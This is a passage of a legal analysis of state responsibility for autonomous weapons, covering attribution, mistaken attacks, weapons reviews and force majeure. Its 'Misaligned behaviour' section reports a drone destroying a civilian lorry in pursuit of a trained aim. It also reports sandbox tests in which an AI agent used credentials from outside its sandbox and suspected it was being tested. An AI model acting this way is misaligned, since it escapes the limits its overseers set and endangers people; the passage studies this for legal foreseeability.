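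Article 8 does matter when a state gives autonomous weapons to a militia. Supplying them would not by itself make the militia's strikes the state's acts. Iwan-Sojka suggests that the rule could apply if the state kept control of the weapons or programmed them in advance to act in a certain way. The Nicaraguan case weighs against this, because the Court included selecting targets among the kinds of support it found insufficient. But the contras could ignore a list of targets, whereas a drone may be locked so that the militia can use it only against targets the supplier has programmed. Locking a drone in this way looks much more like giving an instruction for the particular strike. No international court has decided such a case.

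### Contractors and borrowed crews

If a company only builds or maintains a weapon, its status hardly affects attribution. When soldiers launch a drone after the company's engineers have installed a faulty update, the launch is still the army's act. The company's status matters when its own employees operate the weapon.

Those employees' conduct can be attributed to the state in three ways. Article 4 applies if the state has incorporated them into its armed forces. Article 5 applies if national law empowers their company to exercise governmental authority and the company is doing so at the time. A private firm running a prison is a common example. Using force in a war is at least as clearly a governmental function, so the dispute would probably be over whether the law had empowered the firm or an official had simply signed a contract. If the law had not empowered the firm, a claimant could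 turn to Article 8 and show that the army had instructed it to carry out the mission. If the firm disobeyed its instructions, Article 7 would still attribute its conduct to the state under Article 5 but not under Article 8, which gives governments a reason to keep the arrangement informal.

A state may also be responsible for its own failure to supervise a contractor. The Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding statement on private military companies, separates the duties of the state that hires a company, the state where it is based and the state where it works. Iwan-Sojka proposes a similar division for autonomous weapons that one country produces and another buys and uses in a third. This division would help identify who should have checked the weapon, but it would not make every state in the chain responsible for a strike.

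Article 6 deals with organs that one state places at another's disposal. If a state lends an air defence unit with its crew, Article 6 attributes the unit's conduct to the borrower only when the crew exercises the borrower's governmental authority under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. In most coalitions the lender keeps some command over its troops, so their conduct usually remains attributable to the lender. If the lender supplies only the guns, Article 6 does not apply, because guns are not organs of a state. The borrower's soldiers operate them, and Article 4 attributes those soldiers' conduct to the borrower.

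### Captured and hijacked weapons

A soldier who captures an enemy drone and launches it acts for the soldier's own state. Likewise, if army hackers take control of a drone in flight and steer it into a market, the attack should count as an act of the hackers' state, even though the drone's owner launched it.

Article 4 should still apply if the enemy only jams the drone or feeds it false signals, because the drone is still carrying out the attack its owner launched, using the owner's software. The interference is a separate act by the enemy, which the owner may be able to plead as an excuse. Steering a weapon and misleading it will sometimes be hard to tell apart, for instance when false signals guide a drone to a particular building. The Articles contain no special rule for such cases.

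If the hijackers are private criminals, their attack is not normally any state's act, but the state that owns the drones may still be responsible for its own omissions. The Commission gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. By analogy, a state could be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions if its army left its drones' control links unprotected, or kept launching the drones after learning that criminals could take them over.

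A claimant must also show who controlled the weapon. The Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, warns that tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute it to that government (quoted in Malik et al.). Similarly, a drone's serial number would show which army bought it but not who was directing it when it struck.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that was not originally its own if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The ICJ held in 1980 that this had made the occupation an act of the state. Praise alone would not be enough. But if a government claimed a militia's drone strike on a supposed enemy command post as its own operation, it might struggle to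 deny responsibility for the strike if the building turned out to be a clinic.

### Partners' data and suppliers' weapons

In a coalition, one state may supply the target list and another the drone. The strike is the act of the state that launches it. The partner may be responsible under Article 16, which covers aid or assistance to another state's wrongful act. The partner must know the circumstances of that act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the partner committed it. According to the commentary, the partner must also intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct.

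Iwan-Sojka cites evidence that Britain and Germany gave US forces location data, including targets' phone numbers, for drone strikes in Pakistan that killed many civilians. An assisting state can be responsible even if its aid was not indispensable to the strike. Knowledge and intent are harder to establish, especially after an accident. A partner that passes on the wrong coordinates in good faith does not know it is helping to attack civilians. But if its image-recognition software has repeatedly led an ally to bomb buses and it keeps supplying the software unchanged, it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

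Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by the state receiving the help. Suppose a partner carelessly labels a school as a barracks, and the launching state reasonably relies on the label after making every feasible check. If the launching state has broken no rule, the partner is not responsible under Article 16, even though it made the error. The claimant would then need to show that the partner had breached an obligation of its own. That would be easier if the partner's officers had helped to plan or decide on the attack, because they would have had a duty to take precautions.

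The same limits apply to a state that sells autonomous weapons. It may know that a drone sometimes misidentifies vehicles without knowing that the buyer will use it unlawfully. Unlike Article 16, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires exporting states to assess the risk of serious violations before they approve a sale, but Russia and the United States are not parties to it. A supplier that breaches Article 16 is responsible for its own assistance, while the buyer remains responsible for the strike. A supplier of autonomous weapons may find it harder to claim ignorance than a seller of artillery shells, because a supplier that maintains the software after the sale may receive error reports from every customer's fleet.

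## When does a mistaken attack break international law?

Whether a mistaken attack breaks international law depends mostly on which rule applies. In armed conflict, a state that attacks civilians by mistake has usually broken the law if it could have done more to check the target. If it could not have done more, it may not have broken any rule. Outside armed conflict, a mistaken attack is more likely to be unlawful, especially if the target is an airliner.

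A mistake of fact is a false belief about the facts, such as taking an airliner for a warplane. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general rule about it. The book *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* says the law of state responsibility apparently does not address the consequences of such errors, although states have made a great many of them. Lawyers therefore have to work out whether a false belief matters under each primary rule.

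### What attackers must do in wartime

The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

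Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which protects bystanders by requiring attackers to weigh civilian harm against the value of a military target. A state cannot use this rule to defend a drone attack on a bus that was mistaken for a troop carrier, because there was no military target.

Under the duty of precaution in Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Several states have declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a drone that has no radio link, because its operators cannot act on anything they learn after launch. Unless the drone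 itself can detect that the target is not military, the target can only be checked before launch.

Articles 50 and 52 also require attackers who are unsure to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a house or school has no military use. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. Image-recognition software typically gives a confidence score, such as 80% that a vehicle is a tank. Somebody has to decide beforehand how high the score must be before the weapon fires, and no treaty sets a threshold.

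### Does an honest mistake violate distinction?

If soldiers skip a feasible check, the state has violated Article 57 regardless of what they believed. The dispute is about cases where they made every feasible check and still attacked civilians.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic separates reasonable from unreasonable mistakes in *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, a series he began on EJIL: Talk! in January 2020. Hathaway and Khan (2024) summarise his argument in *“Mistakes” in War*. He argues that an unreasonable mistake, however honest, always violates humanitarian law because the duty to verify already contains a standard of reasonableness. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The crew believed they were hitting a Yugoslav military procurement office, but the error came from an outdated map that somebody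 could have checked. No specific rule deals with reasonable mistakes, but Milanovic infers from the rules as a whole that a civilian's death does not violate them if the attackers complied with every one.

Hathaway and Khan object that this looks like a negligence test, which would be stricter than the recklessness the ICRC requires for a war crime. The objection matters little here, because a state can be responsible even if no one is guilty of a crime.

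Pacholska also thinks that reasonable mistakes do not violate distinction, and relies on two rulings. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body that the two countries set up after their 1998–2000 war, ruled on Ethiopia's claim for civilian property that it said Eritrean shelling had destroyed. The Commission accepted that the damage might well have occurred, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, the English High Court ruled on a challenge to British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, whose aircraft were bombing Yemen. The court said that distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians".

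Neither ruling provides strong support. The Commission's finding shows mainly that damage alone does not prove a breach, since shells that land on houses near a front line may have been aimed at soldiers. The finding did not concern gunners who aimed at a house because they mistook it for a barracks. The High Court's statement was arguably not necessary to its decision, since the parties were arguing about what counts as a "serious" violation. In 2019 the Court of Appeal overturned the result because ministers had not assessed whether earlier Saudi strikes were unlawful.

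Official statements by states give Pacholska's position more support. New Zealand's military manual says that a commander's decision does not become unlawful if a place "honestly believed" to be a military target turns out to be civilian. The American manual requires commanders to act in good faith on the information available at the time, and Israel has called a commander's intent critical. Pacholska found no clear state practice against this position. But these are few states, and two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol.

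The opposing view is that distinction is an objective rule, so an attack on civilians violates it even if the attackers were careful. Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, a British scholar, bases this on the Protocol's wording, which includes "wilfully" in Article 85, where the crimes are listed, but not in Articles 48, 51 and 52. Gaeta also reads the rule this way. Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah replied in a 2021 brief to the European Court of Human Rights that "directing" an attack at someone implies some intent.

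The structure of the Protocol better supports the objective view, which also fits the absence of any general fault requirement in the Articles on State Responsibility. But "object of attack" suggests what the attacker was aiming at, and the little practice there is supports Pacholska. Lawyers advising a government today would probably say that a reasonable mistake is lawful, but that there is a real risk a court would disagree.

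Pacholska also cites the Rendulic rule. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet advance that he expected but that never came. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him, without using hindsight. This was a criminal case, so it does not directly determine when a state breaches international law.

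The rule is also hard to apply when a weapon records information that its commander doesn't see. Suppose a drone's camera takes a clear picture of a school bus, the software labels it a military lorry, and no human sees the picture until after the attack. The commander did not have that information, but in a sense the army did, and it had chosen a design in which nobody would check the picture. It would be odd if that choice made the mistake more reasonable.

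### The sentries and the automatic gun

Pacholska's scenario of villagers fleeing towards a military base has two versions. In the first, the automatic gun flags the villagers as a threat and the commander asks human sentries to check. The sentries confirm that the group appears hostile, and the commander authorises the gun to fire. In the second, the gun fires without confirmation.

Pacholska finds no breach in the first version, assuming the army could not feasibly have done more in the time available. The commander verified the target and made an honest and reasonable mistake. It makes no legal difference whether the false information came from software or from the sentries. In the second version, the army could have asked the sentries but did not, so it violated the duty of precaution. Pacholska concludes that it also violated the principle of distinction, presumably because a mistake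 is not reasonable if a glance might have prevented it.

The result therefore depends on the missing check, not on automation itself. If attackers in a fast vehicle were ten seconds from the fence, no sentry would have time to confirm anything, and the second version might also be lawful on Pacholska's reasoning. The army would then have to justify earlier decisions, such as where to put the gun and whether to fence off the fields.

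The first version also assumes, optimistically, that the sentries could reliably check the target. People tend to agree when a machine marks something as a threat, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If the sentries could make out only shapes in the dark, their confirmation added very little. If the commander knew this, a court could reasonably find a breach, since a check that could not have caught the error hardly counts as verification.

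### Airliners, self-defence and the right to life

Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and lawyers may disagree about whether one exists. On 8 January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American bases in Iraq, Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hathaway and Khan think humanitarian law did not apply because Iran was not in an armed conflict with any of the countries involved. *Iran Plane Downing* (2020), published within a week, argues that Iran probably violated humanitarian law but did not commit a war crime.

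A separate rule protects airliners. Under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted the article in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, but it did not come into force until 1998. Papp (2016) notes that the United States shot down Iran Air flight 655 between those two dates, when the article was not yet in force.

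Article 3 *bis* mentions neither intent nor feasible precautions, though it preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. International Law Blog's *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026) quotes a 2025 decision on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in which the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, called the article's provisions "clear". On a plain reading, a crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber and fires at it has used a weapon against a civil aircraft, so its state is in breach.

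It is unsettled how far the Convention applies in armed conflict. Under Article 89, it does not affect states' freedom of action in war, and Russia argues in its appeal over MH17 that the Council could not rule on events in an armed conflict. It is also unclear how the Convention's ban on using weapons "against" civil aircraft applies when the crew was aiming at something else. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin later said that the missiles had been meant for Ukrainian drones and had exploded near the plane. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026) assesses Russia's responsibility under the Chicago Convention. Russia could argue that it did not use the missiles "against" the airliner, although a state that keeps its airspace open while firing into it has a poor case for leniency.

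A state's duty to make full reparation contains no exception for reasonable errors. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, a student thesis (Regojo Montero, 2022), suggests that such an error should reduce the reparation owed, which might be a sensible compromise.

A state may also claim that it fired in self-defence. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states and makes an exception for self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Sen and Ahmad (2021), in *The Downing of Flight PS752*, argue that a mistaken belief in an attack cannot satisfy this exception. They were law students at the time, and some of their evidence is weak. For example, they cite the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats that it mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. An international inquiry found the firing unjustified, but the inquiry took place 40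 years before the Charter, so it shows little about the Charter's exception.

The ICJ's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, about American attacks on Iranian installations in the Gulf, is better authority for the view that a mistaken belief in an attack does not justify self-defence. The Court held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". It also required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, and found the evidence insufficient. The case was not about mistaken identification, but it would be strange if a state had to prove an attack in court yet could avoid doing so by saying it had believed there was one.

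The law on the right to life is more lenient towards the person who fires, but much less lenient towards the people who planned the operation. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and the car contained no bomb. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. Sen and Ahmad conclude from this that Iran would not be responsible under human rights law if its crew honestly mistook flight 752 for a missile.

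That misreads the case, because Britain lost. The Court found, by ten votes to nine, that the authorities had committed a violation in how they planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects into Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. Milanovic's view of flight 752 is more convincing. According to Hathaway and Khan, he applies the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes to human rights law and the ban on force as well as to humanitarian law. He concludes that Iran violated the victims' human rights even if the mistake was honest, because it was unreasonable. Iran had placed missile units around a civil airport without closing it, and the missile crew fired after failing to reach its command centre.

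### Ten thousand radar tracks

The reasoning in *McCann* suits autonomous weapons because the decisive mistake may be in the design of the whole system. Suppose an air defence battery tracks 10,000 objects by radar, of which ten are hostile and the rest are civil aircraft. Its classifier catches 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the civil aircraft.

The classifier will raise about 9.9 correct alarms (99% of 10) and about 10 false ones (0.1% of 9,990), so about half of its alarms will be false. The maker can still truthfully advertise that it labels 99.9% of tracks correctly, because it errs on only about 10 in 10,000. Hostile tracks are so rare that even a tiny error rate among civil aircraft produces about as many alarms as the real threats do. If the share of hostile tracks, which statisticians call the base rate, is *h*, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.99*h*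 / (0.99*h* + 0.001(1 − *h*)). The table applies this formula to the same classifier in skies with different base rates.

| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 5 | 99.9% |

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within view of many batteries, so even very improbable failures could bring an aircraft down.

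If the battery fires at every alarm when only ten in 10,000 tracks are hostile, the state almost certainly violates Article 57, provided there was time for another check. Operators could look for a transponder signal, call the aircraft by radio, or ask civil air traffic control. If such a check clears 95% of the wrongly flagged aircraft and mistakenly clears 2% of the hostile ones, about 9.7 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so 95% of the remaining alarms are correct. The battery would miss one additional attacker in roughly every 50,000 tracks. Few commanders could call that check unfeasible. The check would have to use different information, though, because a second program that reads the same radar data may repeat the first one's errors.

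The state would also struggle to plead an honest mistake. An officer who knows these figures cannot honestly believe that any particular alarm is hostile, because an airliner is just as likely to have triggered it. The officer is therefore in doubt, even under the British reading.

The defence is stronger in the table's third row, where a mass attack is under way and 99% of alarms are correct, and when the battery has only seconds to react. But a shortage of time does not by itself establish the defence, because the state may have been able to close the airspace, restrict automatic fire to objects too fast to be airliners, or switch on the automatic mode only when it expected an attack. Whether the same software is lawful to use may therefore depend on the day and place.

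A state must also have a realistic idea of its error rate, and its own records may not provide one. Khan, a journalist, obtained more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases the military deemed credible. When The New York Times visited the sites of strikes, it found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and that these accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. In one 2015 case in Mosul, the evidence against two family homes included men standing outside and opening a gate for cars. An army that trained or tested software on such records would build the old errors into it.

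Hathaway argues that states have a legal duty to correct systems that produce repeated mistakes, based on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the rules. Hathaway and Khan leave open how this applies to AI, but the argument seems stronger for AI because every copy of a program has the same flaws.

### Weapons reviews

A legal review should identify some of these problems before anyone uses the weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. No outside body checks the result, and the state does not have to publish it. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

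For the radar classifier, a useful review would have to cover where and how the weapon is used, as well as its software. Engineers often test classifiers on equal numbers of each kind of object. In such a test, 99.9% of alarms would be correct, as the last row of the table shows, but the result would not show how reliable alarms are where most aircraft are airliners. The reviewers could approve the weapon only for certain conditions, and commanders who later ignored those conditions would have difficulty calling the result a reasonable mistake. Retraining can also change what a weapon attacks without changing any physical part. A major modification should trigger a new review, but Article 36 does not specify how much retraining counts as one.

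Pacholska distinguishes a mechanical malfunction, which a state may be able to plead as an excuse, from an overlooked design flaw, which could put the state in breach of Article 36. It is unclear whether a misidentification by AI belongs in either category. Lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a violation of humanitarian law, and Pacholska warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error. The warning is sound, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of airliners may be performing exactly to specification, in which case its false alarms are misidentifications and not malfunctions.

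Boutin goes further and argues that careless development or purchase can itself be a breach. The argument draws on Article 36, the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and states' duties to protect human rights. On this view, a ministry must build legal requirements into the design, test what it buys, and press the supplier for information even if the supplier claims it is secret. If a system cannot be made to comply, the state must stop developing it or redesign it with more human involvement.

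This argument is convincing for a state that holds no review or ignores a bad result. It is less certain for a state that reviews a weapon conscientiously and misses a flaw, because Article 36 requires the state to make a determination but does not guarantee that it will be correct. The other duties Boutin relies on are mostly duties of diligence, so a state that took care but still failed may not have violated them either. Even when a state breaches a duty, compensation covers only the injury the breach caused. If the state skipped the review, the victims' government would have to show that a proper one would probably have found the flaw that killed them.

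### Harm that breaks no rule

Even with the second check, the air defence battery would fire on about one civil aircraft for every 20,000 tracks. If no further precaution was feasible and only humanitarian law applied, then on Pacholska's view the passengers' families would have no claim, and neither would the families of the villagers whom the sentries mistook for attackers. Pacholska argues that this gap comes from humanitarian law itself and that AI is irrelevant to it. That is right as doctrine, but a state that puts the same classifier in hundreds of weapons may cause many more such cases than a few tired sentries would.

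A mistaken attack that does not breach humanitarian law may not breach human rights law either. In its MH17 judgment of July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights observed that mistakes are very common in armed conflict and decided the question by asking whether the state had taken all feasible precautions (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). A state that had taken them might therefore have a successful defence under both bodies of law. Article 3 *bis* could still help the airline passengers, if it applies in wartime, but it would not help the villagers.

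Under an objective reading of distinction, both groups' governments would have a claim, because the weapon attacked civilians, and that would be a breach even if they were reasonably believed to be military targets. This reading would not help bystanders killed in a lawful attack on a genuine military target.

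## Can a state excuse itself by blaming a malfunction or enemy jamming?

Usually it cannot. A state that blames a hardware fault or enemy jamming is relying on force majeure, which excuses conduct the state could not help. Tribunals have rarely accepted this excuse, and an army that chose to launch a weapon will find its conditions especially hard to meet. Still, the excuse has a better chance than some writers on autonomous weapons think, especially when an enemy has interfered with the weapon.

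### What force majeure requires

Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses a state only if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a force is irresistible if the state could not avoid or oppose it by its own means. An event is unforeseen if nobody foresaw it and it was not of an easily foreseeable kind. Either is enough, so a storm that forecasters predicted may still qualify as an irresistible force. One of the Commission's examples is a military aircraft that a storm or a loss of control forces into another country's airspace.

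In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France failed to excuse a broken agreement as force majeure. French agents had blown up the Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a photographer. A New Zealand court sent two of the agents to prison, but the two governments later agreed that the pair would instead spend three years at a French base on the Pacific atoll of Hao. France flew both home early, one for medical treatment, and sent neither back. In 1990 the tribunal rejected the excuse because force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility", not just difficulty or expense. An army that skipped a check on a target because checking was slow or dangerous would fail the same test.

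Under Article 23, a state also cannot plead force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it assumed the risk of that situation. The commentary adds that force majeure does not cover situations caused by a state's neglect, even if the injury was accidental. Its example is the German and French airmen who bombed Swiss towns by mistake during the First World War. Their governments attributed the bombings to the airmen's negligence and undertook to make reparation.

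The state that pleads the excuse has to prove it. According to the commentary, often only that state knows the relevant facts. An army that keeps no usable record of what its drone's software did may therefore be unable to prove a malfunction.

Some lawyers think a state can never plead force majeure in war, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces. Fatemah Albader, a law professor in Kuwait who examined in 2023 how the excuse applies to AI mistakes, thinks it is available in principle. Among other authorities, she cites an arbitration between France and Greece over a lighthouse that Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and that enemy action later destroyed. The tribunal rejected France's claim for its restoration because the destruction was force majeure. This supports her view, but losing a lighthouse to enemy action is very different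 from killing civilians with one's own weapon.

### Between care and neglect

Blaming a malfunction or jamming rarely makes a difference, because an attacker's main duty is to take feasible precautions. If a drone crashes into a clinic because mechanics skipped an inspection that would have found the fault, the state has probably breached that duty, and its neglect also rules out the excuse of force majeure. If everyone involved took all feasible precautions, the state has not breached the duty and needs no excuse.

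Force majeure matters mainly for obligations that a state can breach despite taking care. These may include the ban on attacking civilians (if a court reads it as applying regardless of fault), the ban on using weapons against airliners, and the duty to keep weapons out of other countries' territory.

### Mechanical faults and design flaws

Pacholska usefully distinguishes mechanical malfunctions from design flaws, but her statement that a simple mechanical malfunction is "usually considered force majeure" is too generous to states. A snapped control cable could satisfy Article 23 only if proper maintenance would not have found the weakness and the state had no practical way to make the weapon fail safely. Pacholska also says that malfunctions are inevitable in complex systems, which makes them hard to describe as unforeseen.

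A state has a weaker excuse when the cause is a design flaw, because the flaw comes from the people who specified, tested and bought the weapon. Most software faults are like design flaws in this way. A bug that makes a drone ignore a no-strike zone is a malfunction, since the drone departs from its specification. But the bug was in every copy before launch, and nothing outside the state's control intervened to cause the failure.

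Iwan-Sojka thinks force majeure could cover some design defects that nobody foresaw. In her view, a state may plead it if the state contributed to the accident inadvertently and in good faith, and only hindsight shows that it could have acted differently. This closely follows the Commission's commentary. A state might qualify if it had tested a sensor to the accepted standard and the sensor then failed in a way no known test would have revealed. It would still have to meet the other requirements, including that the cause was beyond its control.

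Albader would exclude even that case, arguing that a malfunction is never beyond a state's control because the state chose to deploy the weapon. By that reasoning, a state would have no excuse when a storm blows its aircraft across a border, because it chose to fly the aircraft, yet the Commission accepts that excuse. Her better argument is that malfunctions are foreseeable. She cites the anti-aircraft gun that killed South African soldiers in 2007 as notice to every state that such weapons can malfunction.

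Courts also have reason to doubt claims of a technical fault, because they are a convenient excuse. In 2021, UN experts on Yemen, whom Pacholska quotes, criticised the Saudi-led coalition's own investigators for how often they blamed "technical error" for civilian losses, while the coalition made no apparent change to its procedures. India first blamed a technical malfunction when one of its missiles landed in Pakistan in 2022, but later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

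### Do known error rates count as an assumed risk?

Albader mainly argues that a state assumes the risk of malfunction and hijacking when it deploys a weapon it knows is vulnerable to both. She concludes that a force majeure defense "must always fail" on this point, even if the state has met every other condition.

The commentary doesn't support so broad a rule, because it requires the assumption of risk to be "unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the obligation is owed". A confidential test report showing that a drone fails once in a thousand flights is not a commitment to anyone outside the ministry. Albader compares autonomous weapons to satellites, but states accepted the risk of satellites by agreeing to the Space Liability Convention and have made no similar agreement for autonomous weapons. A government could assume the risk by publicly promising to accept responsibility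 for every malfunction of its autonomous weapons.

A state can almost never rely on force majeure when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target. An air defence crew that knows its classifier's error rate can estimate how many false alarms to expect, so a false alarm is not an unforeseen event. There is also no outside force that makes the battery fire.

A state may not be able to call a malfunction unforeseen even if the weapon had a perfect test record. Suppose an army flies a drone 300 times without a malfunction. If the true malfunction rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the army cannot confidently rule that rate out. At 1%, 10,000 combat flights would produce about 100 malfunctions. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the army would need about 30,000 test flights without a malfunction.

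A state might reply that it expected some malfunctions but not the particular one that sent a drone into a school. The commentary refers to an easily foreseeable "kind" of event, which suggests that the exact sequence need not have been foreseeable. But a tribunal would have to decide how broadly to define that kind of event. If the definition covered every machine failure, no state could ever plead an unforeseen malfunction, which is roughly the result Albader wants.

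### Misaligned behaviour

When a system's behaviour is misaligned, nothing has broken and no enemy has intervened. The drone that destroyed a civilian lorry to block a bridge was pursuing an aim that its training had rewarded. The state could hardly call this an irresistible force, so it would have to argue that the behaviour was unforeseen. Iwan-Sojka would reject that argument if the system's capabilities and design limitations gave reasonable grounds to foresee the behaviour, even if nobody expected it.

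Tests of civilian AI now provide some of those grounds. Help Net Security reported one set of results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine an AI agent. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

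These results are evidence that a capable AI agent may go beyond the limits set for it, and that developers can reduce this behaviour without eliminating it. They bear only on what is foreseeable. The tests did not involve weapons, and neither percentage can serve as an estimate for a drone. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A defence ministry that fielded a similar agent after reading such results could not plausibly say it did not know that the agent might depart from its instructions.

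The inference is weaker for simpler weapons. A program that only recognises tanks in camera images has far fewer ways to pursue an unintended aim than an agent that plans its own steps. A state could reasonably say that the Anthropic figures were weak evidence of how such a program would behave. Tests on the weapon itself would be much better evidence.

### Drones diverted by jamming

Hostile interference is a state's strongest argument for force majeure, because the state does not control the enemy's transmitters. Several recent drone incidents near the war in Ukraine raise the issue. The drones were probably not autonomous weapons, but Article 23 applies to both in the same way.

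On 18 October 2026 a drone crashed in the Pasvalys district of Lithuania and damaged a moving car, whose occupant was unhurt. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry expressed regret, offered to share information, and said Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone from a military target in Russia. The article mentions no offer to pay for the car, and Ukraine's apology did not admit a breach of international law.

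Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times, on 12 days, according to figures from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six drones fell on Estonian territory, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in March. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through its airspace, and Herem said that the wreckage had provided no evidence that it had. But the possible causes include human or technical errors in setting the routes, in which case Ukraine could not rely on jamming as an excuse.

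Poland was much less accepting when about 20 Russian drones, many of them unarmed decoys, crossed its border in September 2025. Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course. The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that one or two might have strayed by accident, but not so many. Estonia could have doubted Ukraine for the same reason, although the incursions there were spread over months. Governments' reactions probably depend on who sent the drones as well as on technical evidence, so they are a poor guide to what Article 23 requires.

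A plea of force majeure over the car would succeed only if Ukraine proved that jamming diverted this particular drone and that Ukraine could not have prevented the result. Jamming was certainly foreseeable by October, but that does not rule out the plea, because an irresistible force does not have to be unforeseen. Lithuania could ask whether the route passed too close to the border, or whether Ukraine could have fitted the drone with a device to disarm its warhead when it lost its position. Repeated incidents make those questions harder for Ukraine to answer. On the night before 11 November, at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

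The excuse may be even weaker for autonomous weapons. An army that bought drones with onboard AI because it expected jamming will struggle to argue that the jamming was unforeseen. If a drone has no radio link, its operators also cannot correct it when false signals mislead it.

Albader would also reject the excuse when an enemy takes over a weapon completely. She accepts that no autonomous system can be fully secure against hacking, but says that the state could have avoided the harm by not deploying one. Again, this would rule out force majeure for almost any equipment. It is fairer to ask whether the army protected the weapon properly and stopped using it once it learned of a weakness. If hackers steered the weapon, the attack may not be the deploying state's act, and that state would then need no excuse for it.

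### Self-defence, necessity and peremptory norms

The other excuses mostly concern deliberate choices, so they fit accidents poorly. Under Article 21, lawful self-defence can excuse otherwise wrongful conduct, but according to the commentary it does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law. The Commission also left open how self-defence affects third states, so Ukraine's right to defend itself against Russia does not settle what it owes Lithuania.

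Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Iwan-Sojka gives the example of Britain, which in 1967 bombed an oil spill from a Liberian tanker to burn off the oil. She argues that states cannot use this excuse for breaches of humanitarian law, because its rules already take military emergencies into account. In any case, a government that says its drone hit a bus by accident is not claiming that hitting the bus was necessary.

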